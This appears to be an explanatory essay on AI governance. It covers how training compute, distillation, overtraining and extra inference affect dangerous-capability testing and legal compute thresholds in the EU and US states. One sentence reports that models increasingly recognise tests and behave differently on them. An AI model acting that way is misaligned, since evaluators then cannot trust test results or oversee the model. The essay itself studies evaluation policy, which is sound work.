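# How the split of compute between training, distillation and inference changes what AI evaluations must catch

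## Training compute, inference compute and capability evaluation: the basic ideas

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the arithmetic used to run the finished model. Governments and AI companies often use training compute to decide which models need tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers usually examine a model as it is at release. But developers can also train a small model on an unusually large amount of data, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or let a finished model work longer on each task. Any of these can give a model abilities that its training compute alone would not suggest, so the tests may happen too early, use too little compute, or not happen at all.

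### Parameters, tokens and weights

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one node of the network affects another, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

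Training sets the model's parameters in two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful to people. Developers train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning).

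Post-training used to take very little compute for what it achieved. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning uses around 1% of pre-training compute for most models, and no more than about 14% for any model except one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their figures predate the spread of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer and need extra training to do this well.

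The developer also decides who gets the weights. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and outsiders can only send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. (Open-weight does not mean open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private.) Some arrangements fall in between, such as closed models that customers may fine-tune through the interface. Publishing weights is irreversible, which is the most important point for testing. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, and that a user who has them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

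### What it costs to train a model and to run it

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. If a model has N parameters and its developer trains it on D tokens, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Both figures come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. The 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much compute, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contains the same calculation but counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. This makes a large difference for "mixture-of-experts" models,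 which send each token through only part of the network.

*EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, reports that a developer trained a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. Experts for the European Commission analysed the model for guidelines on the EU's AI law. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the figure in the article.

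Running a model with 70 billion parameters uses 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it. That work is a small part of the total when the text is short, but it grows with length, so the rule undercounts when a model has a very long document or work history in its context.

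The two formulas show that a single task takes far less compute than training. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If it then uses 100 million tokens on one attempt at a hard problem, far more than most tests allow, the attempt takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even if the long text doubled that, it would still be less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. A user with one important task can therefore multiply the usual inference compute many thousands of times and still use very little compared with the developer. Over a model's whole life, however, inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, since 2 × N × 3D = 6 × N × D.

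### Several attempts at the same task

One way to spend inference compute is to let the model write for longer. Another is to let it try again. Researchers measure the effect of trying again with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 2% of the time looks nearly useless in a test that allows one attempt. Its chance of at least one success rises to about 18% with 10 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 87% with 100.

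The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a success, but neither is guaranteed. Attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same ways, and if the model lacks knowledge that a task requires, the hundredth attempt will fail like the first. Putting an average success rate into the formula is a mistake for the same reason. If a model solves one task 20% of the time and can never solve nine others, its average success rate is 2%. The formula then predicts that it will solve 87% of the tasks after 100 attempts at each, when it will actually solve about 10%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, show that using the average overestimates success whenever tasks differ in difficulty, so they model the spread of difficulty explicitly.

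Success is easy to recognise in some fields and very hard in others. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked, and 99 failures may matter little. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a dangerous microbe might need weeks in a laboratory to test one set, so a hundred sets would be of little help. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, likewise expects extra inference compute to help most where people can check a solution objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming.

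### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Some of the clearest examples are in cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses. One is a set of 71 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden inside a computer system, so a correct answer proves that it broke in. The other, The Last Ones, is a long simulated attack scored by the share of its 32 steps that the model completes. Biology has no equivalent of the flag, so evaluators may ask the model expert questions or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with, for example, only an internet search.

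A model's score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to bring out the best performance it is capable of. Evaluators can write better instructions, fine-tune the model for the task, give it tools such as a command line, or raise its token budget, the most text it may read and write during one attempt. They can also tell it whether an answer was right and let it continue. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests with and without this feedback. In one condition they told the model whether each submission was correct, and in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved. They deliberately kept their methods simple and present the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

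Test results depend on elicitation, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A success shows that the model has the capability, at least under the conditions of the test, while a failure may mean that the model lacks it, ran out of tokens or had the wrong tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before concluding that a model lacks a capability.

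An evaluation result affects a release decision through a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer or a regulator has set in advance and tied to some action. Many developers publish safety frameworks in which they commit to taking a given precaution before releasing a model that has a given ability. The precaution may be stronger safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls), a release to a small group first, or no release at all.

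Evaluation results can affect how a model is released even when they are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. With open-weight models, however, users can remove the safeguards. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported results for versions it had fine-tuned for harmful uses, which stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a sensible test for an open-weight model because it examines roughly what a malicious user could make of it, but the developer has to anticipate how much effort and inference compute such a user would bring.

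### Why testing centres on the training run

Thorough evaluation is slow and expensive, so regulators want a cheaper way to find the few models that need it. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as that filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so a compute threshold mostly applies to organisations that can afford the testing. They argue that models above the threshold should be evaluated, and that the evaluations, rather than compute, should determine the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as an initial filter, and uses capability thresholds to help decide whether a release or another high-stakes step may go ahead.

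The arrangement is reasonable if training compute predicts capability, a model's capability is fixed once training ends, and the developer controls who can use the model.

The evidence that training compute predicts capability comes from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether it is a usable proxy for risk at all. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link to be gradual. In a 2025 study for the European Commission, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, still considered training compute the best measure available before deployment,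 but wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened. Overtraining means training a model on more data than would give the lowest error for the compute spent. It makes training compute a less reliable predictor of capability because the resulting small model takes little compute to run, and with many attempts it can outperform a larger model that had the same training compute and inference budget.

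A test at release assumes that a model's capability is fixed once training ends, though people seldom state this assumption. The weights do stay the same unless somebody fine-tunes them, but the same weights can fail a task on a small inference budget and solve it on a large one, so one good evaluation may not describe a model for as long as it is in use. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the inference settings as well as the model version with every benchmark result. Adapting the law is harder. Forethought's essay says the present approach "aims to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and how much compute a customer spends on a question is a matter of use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, found none that attached a duty to inference.

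Most remedies for a dangerous capability depend on the developer's control over access to the model. If an evaluation finds such a capability in a closed model, the developer can filter requests, check who its customers are and monitor what they do, all on its own servers. This works as long as nobody steals the weights, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control, but it can test the model before deciding whether to publish. Distillation, the training of a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, weakens both the developer's control and the link between training compute and capability. An outsider can use a closed model's answers to build a student that has some of the teacher's abilities, needs far less compute to train, and runs where the teacher's developer can neither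 monitor nor withdraw it.

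## What sets off an evaluation: compute thresholds in law and company policy

The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois use training compute to identify the AI models that need the closest attention. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the states' is 10²⁶. EU law requires developers to evaluate any model above its threshold. The states require large companies to publish and follow their own procedures for assessing dangerous capabilities, which leaves most decisions about what to test, and when, to the companies.

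### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue or whether the model is open-weight. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

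A developer must estimate the model's total training compute before pre-training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) explains which compute counts toward the total. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In general, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, including pre-training and fine-tuning. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) also counts unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for evaluations, failed experiments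 or training a teacher model for distillation does not count.

Excluding the teacher's own training can keep a student model well below the threshold. Suppose a company has a teacher with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The teacher generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company trains a student with 10 billion parameters on that data, which takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP. The student's total is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If the company published the data, the total would fall to 6 × 10²² FLOP. An outsider who bought the same answers through an API would have to estimate the compute used to generate them without knowing the teacher's size.

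When a company distils its own model, the student might inherit the duties attached to its teacher, even if the student's own compute total is low. The Commission treats everything a developer does with a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the question, and this reading would not cover a student that a different company trained.

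A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present. Erben, Negele and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, which is a quarter of what it used for everything before. An outsider who gave an existing model the same proportion of extra training would stay under the Commission's threshold, even though this kind of training turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

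Small models trained on a lot of data also stay under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Act counts the extra data in full, but multiplying it by a small number of parameters gives a small total. One example in the guidelines is a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/77 of the threshold. Even a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

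The European Commission can also designate such models as systemic risks based on their capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is an advantage over a pure compute threshold, but somebody has to notice the model first. The guidelines list only two events that oblige a developer to notify the Commission, and both depend on training compute. The Commission can add other criteria, such as benchmark results, through further legislation.

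*Beyond Training* is right that the Act's threshold leaves out inference, except where the developer uses it to make training data. The compute that customers use to run a finished model never enters the total, although the duty to assess risks continues for as long as the model is in use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, calls for a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points that the developer defines. It lists inference compute as one possible basis for those points.

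The Commission considers a model that never leaves the company to be on the market if the company uses it for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. A model that only helps researchers build its successor may not meet either condition.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, became the model for the laws in New York and Illinois. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use almost the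 same definition. All three laws also count reinforcement learning, but none mentions synthetic data, a teacher model's compute or inference.

Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a "frontier developer", which in New York and Illinois must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The duties that concern dangerous capabilities apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold and have to publish the short report but not a risk assessment. If a large company releases a capable model that took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the main duties do not apply to that model. Illinois encourages frontier developers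 to report serious incidents with such models, but does not require it.

A large developer must write a framework that sets capability thresholds, describes how it will assess models against them and explains what it will do about the results. It must summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. New York and Illinois do not specify a test, level of elicitation or token budget. The wording of a company's framework would therefore largely determine whether it had to publish a new assessment if it left the weights unchanged but let customers run the model ten times longer on each task.

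The states' rules on internal use are clearer than the EU's. The framework must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

New York's law is also clear about outsiders who modify a frontier model, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it with little compute would not qualify, however large the original training run was. Illinois's wording is looser and might cover such a company.

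The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law does too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its requirements for a framework and an annual audit by an independent third party start in 2028. The auditor must check whether the company complied with the law, including its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models these laws affect at a handful today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

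### The clause that New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models. Its earlier text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. The final Act has no distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that an amendment removed it, along with the $100 million cost test.

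The clause would have covered less than its wording suggests, because the duties in the 2025 text applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A newcomer that spent $6 million on distilling a competitor's model would have owned a frontier model without being a large developer, so it would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own flagships. That would still have been useful, because those models often have many users.

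The final text also dropped a testing requirement whose removal has attracted less attention. The 2025 text required a developer's testing procedure to consider whether someone could run the model with "increased computational resources", or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Evaluations would have had to consider inference compute and distillation whether or not these counted towards a threshold. The final text also omits the earlier ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

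### What the companies commit to

The large developers had their own safety frameworks before any law required them, and the first versions tied testing to compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 after every sixfold increase. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so if two models are trained with the same number of operations, the one trained with better methods has more effective compute. This is a better measure than a plain count of operations, but a company has to infer the adjustment from the model's performance, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

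Later versions rely more on judgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds. In principle that includes small and distilled models, because coverage depends on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into training it. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 kept the fourfold figure as one measure of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. Under that rule a distilled model weaker than the company's flagship needs no full assessment of its own, which is reasonable as long as the same safeguards protect both.

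The policies also made some allowance for gains after testing. Anthropic's first version was meant to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The 2024 version required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, even if the company had not trained a larger model. Google DeepMind's first version likewise called for tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

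*The Inference Gap*, a paper on governance and test-time compute, argues that the EU Act and the companies' policies both assume that training determines capability. This is slightly unfair to the companies, given their policies' clauses on elicitation. But six months is a long interval when a customer can increase the inference budget a hundredfold in an afternoon. A safety margin measured in training compute also doesn't show how much extra inference it would cover.

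OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### What each legal trigger counts

The table compares the legal triggers by the ways a model can gain capability. It includes New York's 2025 text to show what the amendment changed.

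| Route or condition | EU AI Act (10²⁵) | California, New York and Illinois (10²⁶) | New York's 2025 text (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, unusually much data | Counts in full, but the total usually stays under the line | Same | Same |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Not specified |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
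| Distillation | Teacher's training does not count; its writing of private data does | Not mentioned | Covered the student above $5 million in compute, if the developer was large |
| Modification by another company | Duties only above a third of the original compute | New York requires the modifier itself to use enough compute; Illinois is less clear | Not specified |
| More inference by users | Does not count, but risk assessment continues after release | Not mentioned | Did not count, but tests had to consider it |
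| Internal use only | Covers some uses | Large developers report risk assessments to the state | Counted as deployment, with exceptions for development and evaluation |
| Size of the company | Irrelevant | Main duties require revenue above $500 million | Required $100 million in total training compute |

### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily increasing. A smaller model can outperform a larger one, and much of what makes a model useful or dangerous is added after the developer has stopped counting compute. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, adds that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to optimise their models to fall just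 below it without making them safer.

Heim and Koessler accept most of the facts behind this criticism, but they want to use a threshold only as a first filter, and the alternatives also have drawbacks. A benchmark score, for instance, is available only after training, and a developer can influence it. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest setting the threshold relative to the largest known training runs, perhaps one order of magnitude below them, and reviewing it twice a year.

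Much of the disagreement stems from different views of what the threshold is for, a question Erben and colleagues raise but leave to regulators. If the purpose is early warning, a regulator needs to see each new capability when it first appears, which so far has mostly been in very large training runs. It matters less that a distilled model reaches the same level a year later, because the regulator already knows about the capability. If the purpose is to apply safeguards to every model that could help somebody cause a disaster, the distilled model matters just as much as the original, and perhaps more if anyone can download it. A single number can't serve both purposes, because as training methods improve, a threshold meant to cover every dangerous model has to fall, while one meant to follow the frontier has to rise.

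The defence of compute thresholds is most persuasive when they serve as an early warning, and Hooker's objection when they are used to control capabilities that already exist. Extra inference is a problem for both arguments because it can bring out a new capability in a model long after its training has ended.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, try to repair the count. They examine four techniques that could keep a capable model under a threshold, and propose a correction for each:

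- Fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They propose counting it above 15%.
- Reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can save up to about nine-tenths of the training compute. They propose allowing for a saving of up to tenfold.
- Expanding a trained model, by adding parameters and continuing the training, saves between 20% and 76%. They propose adding the saving back.
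- Running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose taking inference into account as well.

A tenfold correction would raise the count for the student in the earlier example from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. A fixed multiplier would also treat a student that learned almost everything from its teacher the same as one that learned only how to format its answers.

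Legislators have adopted some of the paper's proposals. The paper first addressed an American executive order, since revoked, that left it unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. The EU guidelines and the state laws now count all of a developer's own fine-tuning compute, which is stricter than the 15% rule. They became less strict on distillation. The EU excludes the compute used to train the teacher model, and New York deleted its distillation clause.

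A law could avoid the need for multipliers by also covering models based on their performance. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill, also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This clause would have caught a strong model however the developer had made it, but it would have led to an argument about benchmarks every time. The legislature removed the clause before the governor vetoed the bill. Erben and colleagues make the milder proposal that regulators should investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would draw attention to distilled and heavily overtrained models, provided that somebody measures the performance of models below the threshold.

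Inference is the hardest of the four to correct for. Before release, a developer knows how much fine-tuning it did and whether it used a teacher model, but not how long a customer will let the model work. It could count the most inference compute its own service allows. An open-weight model has no such maximum, because the user supplies the hardware and decides when to stop.

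## Small models trained on far more data than usual

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on a modest amount of text or a small model on much more. Both models fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold. The small one predicts text slightly worse but can cost a tenth as much to run, so whoever has it can afford many more attempts at a task.

### The Chinchilla law

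Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the split between size and data that gives the lowest prediction error. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures prediction error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. The second term shrinks more and more slowly as N grows, as does the third as D grows, so putting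 all the compute into either N or D is inefficient. For a fixed amount of compute, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, and the model with the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws had recommended spending most additional compute on size. It advised developers with ten times the compute to use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Many large models of the time were trained on about one or two tokens per parameter, including Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range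 of tasks. Their formula is now known as the Chinchilla law.

Meta's Llama 3 8B is a good example of a model far from the 20-token rule. It has 8 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the rule, the same compute would train a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.55 trillion tokens. The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, which give:

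8 billion parameters: L = 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.084 ≈ 1.95

77 billion parameters: L = 1.69 + 0.081 + 0.159 ≈ 1.93

The small model has more than twice the penalty for limited size but about half the penalty for limited data, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Its loss of 1.95 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 14.2% (as a geometric mean), compared with about 14.5% for the larger model's loss of 1.93. Running the 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 billion FLOP per token, about a tenth of the 155 billion the larger model needs.

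The 2022 constants turned out to be wrong, and correcting them widens the small model's predicted disadvantage in loss from 0.02 to 0.05. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the 2022 paper had rounded the constants too much. The published constants don't match the 20-token rule, since they put the optimal size for 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP at about 36 billion parameters. The revised constants are consistent with the rule and predict losses of 2.02 for the small model and 1.97 for the large one.

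With the 2022 constants, a model that followed the 20-token rule would need about 60% as much training compute to match the small one. With the revised constants, it would need only 18% and would have 33 billion parameters. Training compute therefore tends to overstate what an overtrained model can do in a single attempt. All of these figures are extrapolations, because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount of data in the original experiments.

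### Why developers overtrain

The 20-token rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that is all it does. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, included this cost. They assumed that a developer wants a particular loss and can predict how many tokens the model will process for its users, and then looked for the size and amount of data that minimise

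6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed for users)

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead would save 17% of the total compute. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

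By the same reasoning, a model like Llama 3 8B uses less total compute than a model of equal loss that follows the 20-token rule if it processes more than about 3 trillion tokens at inference, according to the 2022 constants, or about 12 trillion, according to the revised ones. A popular model can reach either figure, since demand can exceed billions of tokens a day.

Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to check that small models keep improving with more data. The loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried, but only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger ones stopped at 1,000 or fewer. They found that a formula fitted only to models trained on ordinary amounts of data overestimates the benefit of adding much more, so the true gap between the 8-billion and 77-billion-parameter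 models may be wider than even the revised constants suggest.

Their calculation assumes that the model answers each request once. Roberts and colleagues asked what a developer should train if users will make many attempts at each task and need only one to succeed. Their "train-to-test" law optimises model size (N), training data (D) and the number of attempts (k) together. It sets separate limits on training compute, 6 × N × D, and inference compute, 2 × N × k, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. One version of the law adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla formula, so that the loss falls as k grows. The other predicts pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Under both versions, the optimal model is much smaller and trained on much more data than under the Chinchilla law.

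They fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. To validate it, they refitted it to only the 85 models trained on ordinary amounts of data and used it to predict the results of the 21 overtrained models. The average error was 2.8% for the fit to all 106 models and 8.4% for the fit to 85, and both fits were somewhat too optimistic. They then compared models with equal training and inference compute, and the best overtrained model won on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time, against 27.3% for a compute-optimal model with 455 million. The inference budget allowed the smaller model about 27 attempts and the larger one about two.

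Overtrained models kept their advantage over compute-optimal ones after fine-tuning, although the best model was a little less overtrained than before. For example, on SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% after one kind of fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for the best compute-optimal model.

This is good evidence that overtraining and repeated attempts work well together, but only for very small models and simple tasks. None of the models had more than a billion parameters, and four of the eight tasks were sets of short questions written by other AI models. On one of the other tasks, ARC-Easy, the overtrained model scored 0.14% against 0.07% before fine-tuning, both too low to be useful. Roberts and colleagues extend their recommendations to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of the largest training run in their data. The result also matters only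 where somebody can recognise a successful attempt.

If the result does hold for larger models, it matters a lot for testing. Suppose the 77-billion-parameter model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model can make about ten attempts with the same inference compute, so if the attempts are independent, it can match the larger model with a success rate of only about 1% per attempt. An evaluator who gave each model one attempt would probably conclude that the small one was harmless.

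### How quickly models are shrinking

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the sizes of released models with the sizes the Chinchilla law recommends for their training compute. It estimates that the ratio of actual to recommended size falls by 42% each year, halving about every 15 months.

Models may still be growing in absolute terms. If a developer quadruples its training compute in a year, the optimal size doubles, so a model whose size relative to the optimum has fallen to 0.58 of its former value would still have 16% more parameters than the last one. The estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. For mixture-of-experts models, Ruiloba Portilla counts only the "active" parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. This is the right figure for the compute needed to run a model, but the user still has to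 store all the other parameters.

Better data can further reduce the number of active parameters a model needs. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its newer model V4.1-Flash, with at most 16 billion active parameters, performs about as well before post-training as its V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training data. Such a gain is a bigger problem for compute thresholds than overtraining, because it lets a model do more with the same compute.

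### What limits the shrinking

Under the Chinchilla law, even infinite data cannot remove the penalty for a model's limited size. With the 2022 constants, the 8-billion-parameter model would match the 77-billion-parameter one after about 38 trillion tokens, but with the revised constants it never would. Sardana and colleagues saw no sign of a size below which a model cannot catch up, but their evidence was that the loss kept falling, which it can do without ever reaching a larger model's loss.

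In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what small models fail to learn. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two simple tasks they had invented, comparing symbols and a form of addition. The examples appeared at frequencies ranging from about a thousand per batch (the group of texts a model processes between adjustments) to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare.

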